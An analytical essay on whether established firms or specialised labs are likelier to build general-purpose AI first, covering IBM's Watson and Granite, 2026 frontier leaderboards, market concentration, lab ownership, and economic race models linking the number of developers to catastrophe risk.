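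In medicine, McCorduck lists IBM partnerships with the Mayo Clinic, the Cleveland Clinic, Memorial Sloan Kettering and others, and reports that Watson was identifying seven cancer-related proteins a year, compared with one a year by older methods. Recommending treatment was harder, because doctors often disagree and may not learn for years who was right. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained Watson's cancer adviser partly on invented patients. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described some of its recommendations as unsafe and incorrect. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had already shelved a separate Watson project after spending $62 million. IBM had paid about $4 billion for companies with medical data and software, and in 2022 it sold much of the business to an investment firm, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

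Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive since 2020, thinks the company arrived "a little too early", according to Decoder's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna says there is no AI bubble after all*. Spoken Goods' *Decoder with Nilay Patel* summarises his explanation that older AI systems didn't scale because they were custom-built and needed a lot of labelled data. Language models do differ in this respect, since they learn from unlabelled text. But being early should have helped IBM notice the new method, and it kept selling Watson to hospitals for years after Google published the transformer.

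### What IBM builds now

IBM still trains its own language models, called Granite, and publishes their weights. They are small enough for a business to run on its own computers. The flagship model that IBM submitted for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) was Granite 3.3. Its larger version has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 12 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used above for BLOOM, training it took

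6 × 8×10⁹ × 1.2×10¹³ ≈ 6×10²³ operations,

or about one eight-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4, which came out three months later. IBM has since released larger Granite models, but none near the frontier.

The company puts more emphasis on software for managing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Computer Weekly's *IBM*, a report from the company's 2026 conference in Boston, describes watsonx Orchestrate, which lets businesses deploy thousands of agents from several suppliers, enforce rules on them and audit their work. Salesforce and Adobe have made their agents available through it. Krishna compared the AI industry to the early market for personal computers, in which a dozen companies competed to make the processors, one design won, and competition moved on to the operating system. He likens AI models to the operating system and thinks the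 real value comes from the applications that run on top.

*In The Age Of AI, 'Who Do You Want To Trust?'* (Millward, 2026) reports that IBM's AI business had more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue in early 2026. In that interview, Krishna said he wants IBM to be known for four platforms: mainframes, hybrid cloud (software that runs partly on a customer's own machines and partly on rented ones), AI and quantum computing. He did not list general-purpose AI as one of them.

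IBM's budget is also much smaller than the leaders'. In 2024 it spent about $1 billion on buildings and equipment, compared with about $52 billion at Alphabet. It spent $7.5 billion on research and development, which also covers mainframes and quantum computers, compared with about $49 billion at Alphabet. IBM's 2025 profit of $10.6 billion would pay for less than three weeks of Alphabet's capital spending at its latest rate.

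### Krishna's odds and his forecast

In December 2025, several news outlets reported that Krishna put the chance of reaching AGI between 0 and 1 percent. In *Trillions in AI spend, “Near Zero” Odds of AGI from Today’s Tech*, Williams traces the remark to an interview with Nilay Patel for The Verge's podcast *Decoder*. *Decoder* released the interview on 1 December and titled the transcript *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*.

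Krishna's estimate covers only the current set of AI technologies, which makes it narrower than some retellings suggest. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that AGI "will require more technologies", and he suggested combining language models with methods that store knowledge explicitly. His odds therefore don't measure how likely general-purpose AI is. They would also be hard to check, because labs change their methods every year. If a lab built general-purpose AI in 2030, Krishna could fairly say that it had added something that did not exist in 2025.

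He gave the odds while arguing that AI data centres won't pay for themselves. He estimated that filling a one-gigawatt data centre with chips costs about $80 billion, and that companies pursuing AGI had committed to about 100 gigawatts. That comes to $8 trillion, and he said in remarks quoted by IT Jungle (2025) that they would need roughly $800 billion of profit a year to cover the interest. This assumes an interest rate of 10 percent, which is high for the largest firms. But he also said that the chips need replacing after five years, and spreading $8 trillion over five years would add $1.6 trillion a year.

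The sums are a reasonable warning to investors, though most of the $8 trillion is only planned. Spending that much would take about eleven years at the combined rate Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have planned for 2026. A bad investment can also produce a working technology. Many nineteenth-century investors lost their money on railways that people kept using.

In November 2026 Krishna forecast that open-weight models would process 80 percent of all tokens within three to five years, and proprietary models the rest. EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens*, which takes the forecast from an NDTV interview, notes that the figure measures use, not revenue. It also gives little indication of who will build general-purpose AI first. A bank might send millions of routine letters through a free model and save its hardest problems for an expensive one, so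 the leading system could have a small share of tokens. Krishna also said that American companies lead in frontier science and very large models.

Both of Krishna's predictions suit IBM. It sells software for running and supervising other companies' models, so it gains if models become cheap and interchangeable. He told Masters of Scale's *IBM’s $10 billion bet on what comes after AI* that he expects foundation models to "become commodities". Whether he believes this because of IBM's strategy or chose the strategy because he believed it, his doubts about the frontier labs are weaker evidence than they would be from someone whose company stood to lose if they were right.

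### Why IBM isn't at the frontier

Lack of money explains IBM's position today much better than it explains how IBM got there. In January 2014 IBM announced it would invest $1 billion in Watson, more than Google reportedly paid for DeepMind that month. IBM spent nearly $14 billion buying back its own shares that year. In July 2019, the month of Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, IBM completed its purchase of Red Hat, a business software company, for $34 billion. IBM could have afforded to compete when a frontier model cost a few million dollars to train, but in 2026 Anthropic spent nearly as much on compute and infrastructure in one quarter as IBM earned in all of 2025.

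There is also little sign that IBM stayed away from general-purpose AI because it thought the technology was dangerous. Around 1960 its managers were worried about sales and shareholders. IBM has sometimes given up a product on principle. Krishna told Congress in 2020 that the company would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition because of concerns about surveillance and racial profiling, but this was a small business for IBM. The company is not known to have built a frontier model and then declined to release it.

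Disbelief in the goal probably mattered more. If Krishna's 1 percent estimate is right, a company that spends $100 billion pursuing AGI with today's methods would need a return of over $10 trillion if it succeeded to break even on average. Few boards would approve that. But he gave that estimate in 2025, when IBM was already far behind. In the previous decade, IBM was sceptical of general-purpose AI but very optimistic about AI products of a different kind. Its advertising for Watson promised a great deal, and the products then did badly.

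IBM's business model is the explanation that best fits the whole period. The company sells to large organisations that want reliable systems connected to their own records, and its consultants earn money by fitting those systems to each client. Krishna told Millward that some financial work needs 99.9999 percent accuracy and that AI tools are too risky for it. A customer with that requirement would have had little use for GPT-3, which often made up facts. The disk manufacturers Christensen studied had the same problem, because their best customers didn't want small drives. Watson also fits this explanation, since IBM sold a system with some general ability as a series of custom projects.

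IBM's history disproves the claim that an early start and plenty of money are enough, but few people who bet on established firms believe that every such firm will succeed. Their view requires only one of them to build general-purpose AI first, and Google could do so. People who favour specialised labs can point out that others turned IBM's early ideas into leading systems, but one of those others was Google, also an established firm.

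IBM is also a problematic example. It comes to mind because it was once the most powerful company in computing, and companies picked at their peak tend to look worse later. In 1960, IBM would have been a sensible guess for the company most likely to build general-purpose AI. People who name Google today have better evidence, because Google is spending heavily on the problem, but its position could change as IBM's did.

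### Disclosure and safety commitments

IBM does lead the field in disclosure. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives IBM 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's three editions. The 13 companies averaged 41 (the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives 40), so the other twelve averaged about 36. IBM scored 64 in 2024, according to Nemko Digital, a firm that sells AI compliance services.

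The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering how a company built its model (including the data and compute), the model itself, and its use and effects after release. One indicator, for example, is whether the company discloses the model's size, architecture and types of input and output. The researchers ask each company for a report on the indicators and score the answers. Seven companies, including IBM, submitted reports for the 2025 edition. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. They made several indicators stricter than in 2024, so IBM improved more than its 31-point rise shows.

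IBM also belongs to two groups that tend to score well. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models, and developers of open-weight models outscored developers of closed models in every part of the index. IBM has commercial reasons to be open. It promises to defend customers against copyright claims over Granite's output, which would be reckless if it didn't know what was in the training data. Its disclosures also give away little, because leading labs already know how to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Nemko Digital describes transparency as IBM's selling point and says the company doesn't claim to beat other labs on quality.

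A company can score well by describing its practices clearly even if they are weak, so the index doesn't measure how safe a model is. Nemko Digital reports that IBM has certification for its Granite models under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This certification has a similar limit. An auditor checks that the organisation assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and keeps records. This should catch careless mistakes, but the auditor doesn't certify that a model is harmless.

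IBM has also signed the main voluntary commitments. In September 2023 it joined a White House agreement to test models before release, partly through outside testers, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 it was one of 16 companies that promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies with such frameworks, and IBM wasn't one of them.

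That omission has mattered little so far, because small Granite models are unlikely to come near the dangers those frameworks cover. IBM can publish almost everything about these models without helping anyone build a weapon, and it has never had to choose between finishing a safety test and keeping a lead. In 2025 it also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models, and the law presumes a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training Granite 3.3 took about a seventeenth of that.

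## Who leads at the end of 2026, and by how much

Two specialised labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 97 percent of the time between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and the start of September 2026. OpenAI led for most of that time. Google led for 39 days. But both labs rent most of their computers from established firms that have also invested heavily in the labs. By November, Google was close behind the leader or level with it.

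### The leading developers

The last column of the table gives each developer's best score among models released by 2 August 2026, from Epoch AI.

| Developer | Origin | Owner | Main source of compute | Best ECI score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Specialised lab, 2021 | Founders, staff and investors, including Amazon and Google | Rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft | 162.5 |
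| OpenAI | Specialised lab, 2015 | A nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, other investors and staff | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others | 161.7 |
| Alibaba | Established firm, 1999 | Public shareholders | Its own cloud | 156.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Specialised lab, 2010; bought by Google in 2014 | Alphabet | Its own data centres and chips | 154.6 |
| DeepSeek | Specialised lab, 2023 | Mainly its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Mostly its own clusters | 154.4 |
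| Meta | Established firm, 2004 | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes | Mostly its own data centres | 154.3 |
| xAI | Specialised lab, 2023 | SpaceX, since February 2026 | Its own data centres | 153.9 |
| Mistral | Specialised lab, 2023 | Founders, staff and investors, including the Dutch firm ASML | Rented, with some of its own | 142.5 |
| Xiaomi | Established firm, 2010 | Public shareholders | Little disclosed | Not scored |

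SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, now owns xAI much as Google owns DeepMind, so if xAI won, people would have the same argument about whether the lab or its parent company deserves the credit.

Spending predicts the scores poorly. Amazon plans the largest capital spending of the four American giants in 2026, yet its best model in the table, Nova Pro, scores 124, below GPT-4. Microsoft's best is Phi-4, at 131. Both companies have newer models that aren't in the table, but of the four only Google has ever held the record.

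OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had already passed Google's score of 154.6 in December 2025, so in early August 2026 Google was nearly eight months behind, as were Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. Mistral was more than nineteen months behind. Two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot, were ahead of Google, at five months behind. Moonshot is a specialised lab founded in 2023, and its Kimi K3 scored 157.3.

The newsletter Transformer attributes China's lag to a shortage of chips. Its article *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* says the US has about ten times as much compute as China and, as a result, leads by about seven months. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that it was three to six months behind the leaders, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). But V4 scored slightly lower on the ECI than GPT-5 had the previous August,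 which put DeepSeek more than eight months behind by that measure.

### Counting records and counting days

If we count one record for each day on which a new model took first place, Epoch's table gives 18 records from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model had beaten Fable 5 by the end of August.

| Developer | Records | Days in first place, to 1 September 2026 | Points added to the record after GPT-4 |
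| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 13 | 1,020 | 29.3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 208 | 2.3 |
| Google | 2 | 39 | 4.7 |

OpenAI is far ahead on every measure, but whether Anthropic or Google comes second depends on the measure. Anthropic's three records beat the previous best by only 0.3, 1.2 and 0.8 points, but two of them stood for twelve weeks. Google's two records were bigger jumps, but OpenAI overtook them in 16 and 23 days.

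Counting records favours companies that release often. OpenAI gets one record for GPT-5 Pro, which beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and one for o1-mini, its first reasoning model, which beat the previous best by 6.6 points. If we also count models that beat all earlier ones but came out on the same day as a stronger model, OpenAI's total rises to 18 and the others' don't change. Counting days favours companies that led when releases were rare. GPT-4 led for 352 days, more than a quarter of the period, and Epoch AI finds that the median lead since then has been about seven weeks.

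A small revision to the scores can shift many days in the lead from one company to another. The September table puts Fable 5 at 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. An earlier Epoch table had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. With the earlier scores, Anthropic would lose 84 of its 208 days in the lead to OpenAI. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the index can't clearly separate the two models.

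Both counts also use public release dates. A lab that finishes a model in March and tests it until June is counted from June, even if it was the first to finish, which is the kind of lead that matters most for safety.

### The autumn of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the record in September, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October. Then three companies released new flagships within ten days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to the 10th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to the 17th and Google's Gemini 4 Neon to the 18th.

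PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score that combines many tests. That moved it past Gemini 4 Carbon, so Google had been in the lead, at least briefly. Anthropic's own results show Carbon slightly ahead on one test of automating tasks, by 53.9 percent to 51.4, and Anthropic has little reason to invent a result that favors a rival.

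A model with higher test scores can also be less useful. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in December but thought it had gone backwards in many practical ways, and kept using Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5.5 for most work.

A leading model can lose its place within a year. According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, the model ranked first of 147 when Google released it in November 2025 and now ranks 55th of 240. The highest score on the index is now 173, twenty points above Gemini 3 Pro's.

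None of these companies has clearly built general-purpose AI in the sense used here. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects, such as design and data work, and measures how many they finish to a standard a client would accept. The best score Epoch lists is 41 percent, which falls short of "most" but is far above the 1 percent that Gemini 3 Pro scored. Progress is uneven across tasks. thezvi's late-November round-up, *AI #196*, reported that Claude and a human collaborator had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but described AI systems as still "remarkably bad" at writing.

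### How concentrated the field is

The Herfindahl index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's study with data to July 2026, applies the index to each layer of the industry.

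| Layer | What the shares measure | Index | Equal firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developers | Frontier models released in 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Model usage | Traffic on the OpenRouter platform, July 2026 | 1,149 | 9 |
| Cloud computing | Revenue in 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | Sales in 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Market share in 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

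The first row makes the race look wide open because it defines the frontier generously. Akimitsu's sample has 164 frontier models for 2025, but only seven models set an ECI record that year. If we treat each company's share of days in first place as its market share, the same index comes to about 6,800, as if one and a half equal firms had shared the lead. This is an unusual use of the index, because first place isn't a market, but it does show that very few of the many companies that can build a good model build the best one.

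The usage figure is weak for a different reason: it comes from OpenRouter, so it leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. OpenRouter lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one account, which attracts people who shop around on price. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 percent of its traffic in July, but that doesn't show that Chinese companies are likely to build general-purpose AI first.

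A company can also lead in use without having the most capable model. In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) score a system for an institution by adding up its capability, trustworthiness, affordability and compliance with local rules, each weighted by how much the institution cares about it. They assume that capability rises with model size to the power 0.076, so a model ten times larger is only about 19 percent more capable. They also assume that trust falls with size beyond some point, so an institution that cares mostly about trust should prefer a smaller model. The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the second is doubtful because a bigger model may make fewer mistakes. Two of the paper's three authors work for a company, Ekta. As with Krishna's token forecast, what institutions use doesn't show who will build general-purpose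 AI first.

The most concentrated layers of the supply chain belong to companies that aren't competing to build general-purpose AI. Taiwan's TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging, and ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. These suppliers, and the governments that regulate their exports, can affect who builds it first. Concentration by country is also high and rising. Akimitsu's index for the nationality of frontier developers rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models from part of the year.

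### Who owns and supplies the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have tied themselves to the same few companies. The table lists the main ties that they had announced or the press had reported by February 2026.

| Established firm | Ties to OpenAI | Ties to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | About 27 percent of the shares after a restructuring in October 2025; OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services | Promised to invest up to $5 billion; Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of cloud services |
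| Amazon | Promised to invest up to $50 billion; a $38 billion cloud contract over seven years | Invested $8 billion by late 2024; builds very large data centres for Anthropic |
| Google | Rents computers to OpenAI; no known stake | About 14 percent of the shares in early 2025; up to a million of Google's own AI chips |

Some of this money returns to the firms that invest it. Anthropic promised to spend six times as much on computing from Microsoft as Microsoft promised to invest in Anthropic. The arrangement also means the established firms can gain even if their own models lose. If Anthropic's value rose by $100 billion, Google's 14 percent stake would gain $14 billion, and Google would also have been paid for the computing it rented to Anthropic.

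Anthropic and OpenAI run on established firms' machines, but formally each lab still decides whether to delay or order a release, which is the power that matters for safety. Google's stake in Anthropic came with no votes and no board seat. Anthropic also uses three suppliers, so no single one could easily stop its work by cutting it off. OpenAI was more exposed when Microsoft was its only cloud provider, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud contracts in the restructuring.

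A supplier can still have influence without votes. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to go. The board reinstated him within five days. The offer was credible because Microsoft already had the computers OpenAI's researchers needed and a licence to OpenAI's technology, which a start-up would have lacked.

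I would therefore count both labs as independent in deciding what to build, though they depend on others for the means to build it. Each side of the original argument was partly right. Established firms paid for much of the work at the frontier, as their supporters expected, but researchers at other companies reached it first.

### Whether the labs are still newcomers

In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief said that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. The following month Anthropic put its own at $14 billion. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a growing company it is higher than the last full year's revenue. Both figures are unaudited company statements, and they may not be comparable. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud firm that keeps $20, one lab might report $100 in revenue and another $80.

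Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, more than IBM's stock-market value. OpenAI agreed to a funding round that month that valued it at $730 billion before the new money. Both valuations come from private deals with a few investors, some of whom also supply the companies, so they are less reliable than the price of a widely traded share.

Both sets of figures are now old. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, almost three times the revenue it had announced in February. It could not have sustained that without much higher revenue, much more money from its investors, or both.

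The two labs are arguably now large firms in every way that affects their incentives. They have popular products that a better rival could displace, big customers who want reliability, and investors who expect a return. They also have to compete on price. Anthropic charged $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $50 for the previous version. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon at $10 and planned to raise the price to $20 in December. Google's search profits let it keep prices low for longer than a company whose whole income comes from its models.

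OpenAI and Anthropic now worry about their products as an established firm does, but unlike IBM or Google, they have no older business to fall back on. If AI models stop improving, Alphabet will still have search, while OpenAI and Anthropic will have enormous bills for computers. This gives them a stronger reason to keep improving their models, and makes a long pause more expensive for them.

### Forecasts of who will be first

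The forum participant who gave Google a 50 percent chance in 2017 might still defend that figure. A forecast from early 2025 has done worse. A commentator in an online discussion listed seven contenders: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, a possible secret American government project, DeepSeek, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist. The commentator ranked xAI first because of Musk's position in the Trump administration. Musk fell out with Trump within months, and xAI has not held the ECI record in the period Epoch's table covers. The commentator also left out Alibaba and Moonshot.

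Another participant suggested that a hundredfold advantage in compute is decisive, a tenfold advantage matters about as much as technical skill, and a threefold advantage hardly matters. Google's capital spending is about five times what Anthropic spends on compute, which by this rule would leave the outcome open. The rule is only one person's judgment, but it fits the American lead over China reasonably well.

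Prediction markets mostly cover easier questions than who will build general-purpose AI first. On Polymarket, people bet real money on which company will have the best model at the end of a given month, and the site has settled those bets using a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers. Those odds are of little use for predicting who will build general-purpose AI. A market on that would need a definition that bettors accept, and would tie up their money for years. People who expect the technology to overturn the economy may also not care much about collecting their winnings.

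Before Fable 5, Anthropic and Google had taken first place from OpenAI four times, and each time OpenAI set the next record. That is some evidence that OpenAI has a lasting advantage. But if records keep falling every seven weeks and general-purpose AI is five years away, about 37 more will be set before it arrives, and Google needed only a few months to make up most of its deficit in 2026. I think OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are well ahead of everyone else. My crude forecast is that OpenAI or Anthropic is somewhat more likely than Google to build general-purpose AI first, but I don't have much confidence in that.

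### What would favour each view

If Google took the record and kept it for a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the case for established firms would be much stronger. It would be stronger still if the labs slowed down at the same time because they couldn't rent enough chips. A takeover of either lab by one of its suppliers would also strengthen the case.

The case for specialised labs would be stronger if OpenAI and Anthropic kept trading the lead while renting computers from others, and stronger still if a new company joined them. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief founded in 2025, released a model in July 2026 that scored 150.2, about the same as GPT-5 eleven months earlier. If the company reached first place in the next year or two, it would be hard to argue that newcomers can no longer reach the frontier.

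Meta is a useful test of whether money is enough to lead, because it has plenty of money and is determined, yet it was still nearly eight months behind in August. If it stays that far behind, that would suggest money alone is not enough. SpaceX faces a similar question with xAI. In a November round-up, thezvi suggested that it "should probably give up and serve the compute", meaning that it should rent its data centres to better labs. SpaceX would then be another established firm that supplies the leading labs without leading itself.

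The evidence that would settle who leads may not be public when it first appears. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to verified organisations, and OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. A lab with a much more capable model would have stronger reasons to restrict it, and might use it to build the next model before telling anyone.

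## Whether fewer developers means safer development

Since GPT-4 lost first place, the typical leader has stayed in front for about seven weeks, which leaves little time to test a model before a rival overtakes it. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of races in which each developer gains by moving faster than the others. Most of these models imply that fewer developers would be safer. But in some of them, making first place less valuable or slowing every developer together reduces the danger at least as much as removing a developer does. Nobody has watched a race to general-purpose AI from start to finish, so the numbers in these models come from assumptions, and the models are mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

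### Cutting precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes one of the earliest and simplest models of teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

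A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, so it has no reason to skimp on safety. For a team with e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

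s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams make each one less careful, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from a risk it runs only by winning.

The model also covers teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. The table applies the model's formulas to teams with the highest enmity (e = 1) when μ is 2, so the range of skill is twice the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

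| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If every team knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every column. Information also raises it, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and one that knows it has a close rival takes risks to stay ahead. With three teams that know everything about each other, halving enmity (e) cuts the chance of disaster from 53 to 32 percent, a bigger improvement than removing one team. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. By the same reasoning, Google's stake in Anthropic should make Google slightly more careful, since Google gains something if Anthropic wins.

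More teams make disaster more likely, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. This case doesn't much resemble the current race, because labs publish test scores and know roughly where their rivals stand.

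### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so a chip or an engineer assigned to one is unavailable for the other. In this model, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts more of those resources towards speed. General-purpose AI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in what the paper calls "doom".

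Holding the total pool of resources fixed separates the effect of competition from the effect of money. Splitting one lab with 900 engineers into three labs with 300 each leaves the number of engineers the same but changes what their managers want them to do. A real newcomer such as xAI adds money and chips as well as competition, so its arrival has both effects.

Their model also contains a critical market size above which firms race to achieve general-purpose AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, a firm expects to gain from achieving it.

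A small example shows how a firm can rationally keep racing even when it expects a loss. Suppose two equal firms are racing. The winner gains 100 if its system is safe, each firm loses 200 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. Winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. Losing is worth −80, because the loser bears the same risk with no chance of the prize. A firm with an even chance of winning therefore expects −50. If it leaves and the danger stays the same, it expects −80, so it keeps racing. Leaving would be better only if it cut the chance of disaster below 25 percent, which is less likely when many other firms remain.

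UChicago Harris's account of the research (2026) suggests this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology, ask for regulation and still invest billions in it. A rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to keep up, so a selfish firm could sincerely want one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the week before. His statement fits the theory, but a company that wanted rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow could say the same thing.

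*The Suicide Region* (2025), another race model, concludes that the race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from a disaster, and calculates how much liability that would take. In its example, both firms lose 200 in a disaster, and neither can avoid the loss by leaving the race. A further penalty of more than 150 that fell only on the firm responsible would make leaving better than racing. But nobody could collect the penalty after a disaster that killed everyone.

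In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings general-purpose AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can make them safer, because they can work on safety as well as speed. A government that restricted chips in such a market could therefore increase the danger. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A public project can also help in the model if it puts safety first and private firms respond by becoming more cautious.

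### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the pressure to race. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety and decides how to split the rest between research on more capable models and serving customers. More research shortens the period. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

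Delay has two effects on the danger. It gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of running systems that may already be dangerous. Gan measures the total danger as a cumulative hazard H, which gives

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 1.39, for example, gives a probability of 75 percent.

The central quantity is a "hurdle". It is the amount by which one more month of delay by every lab would have to reduce the hazard before each lab would choose that delay for itself:

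hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1) × Π/(Π + NB).

N is the number of labs, and r is the discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers profits now to profits a month later. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month. Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and B is what each surviving lab is worth whether or not it wins the prize. The fraction Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Because Gan sets Π at three times B, this share is half when there are three labs.

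The contest sensitivity κ measures how much arriving earlier helps a lab win. Gan's value is 0.075 a month, so each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, and a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. The factor N − 1 is the number of rivals from whom a faster lab can take the prize.

With three labs, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent through earlier profits and by 2.5 percent through better odds of winning. A month's delay therefore lowers its expected payoff by 2.75 percent. But when only one lab slows down, it removes a third of the hazard that a slowdown by all three would remove. For a lab to accept a month's delay, the added safety from a delay by all three would therefore have to raise its expected payoff by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent,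 each lab would refuse to delay unless a month's delay by all three would lower that chance by about two percentage points.

| Developers | Nr | Contest part | Hurdle | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two racing labs | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
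| Four racing labs | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row shows what the labs would choose if they had to pick one speed for all of them. Someone wins the prize at any speed, so the discount rate is the only remaining reason to hurry. The labs would devote 0.06 percent of compute to research, which is close to a complete stop. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than a year, the lowest chance of catastrophe it could achieve is 47 percent.

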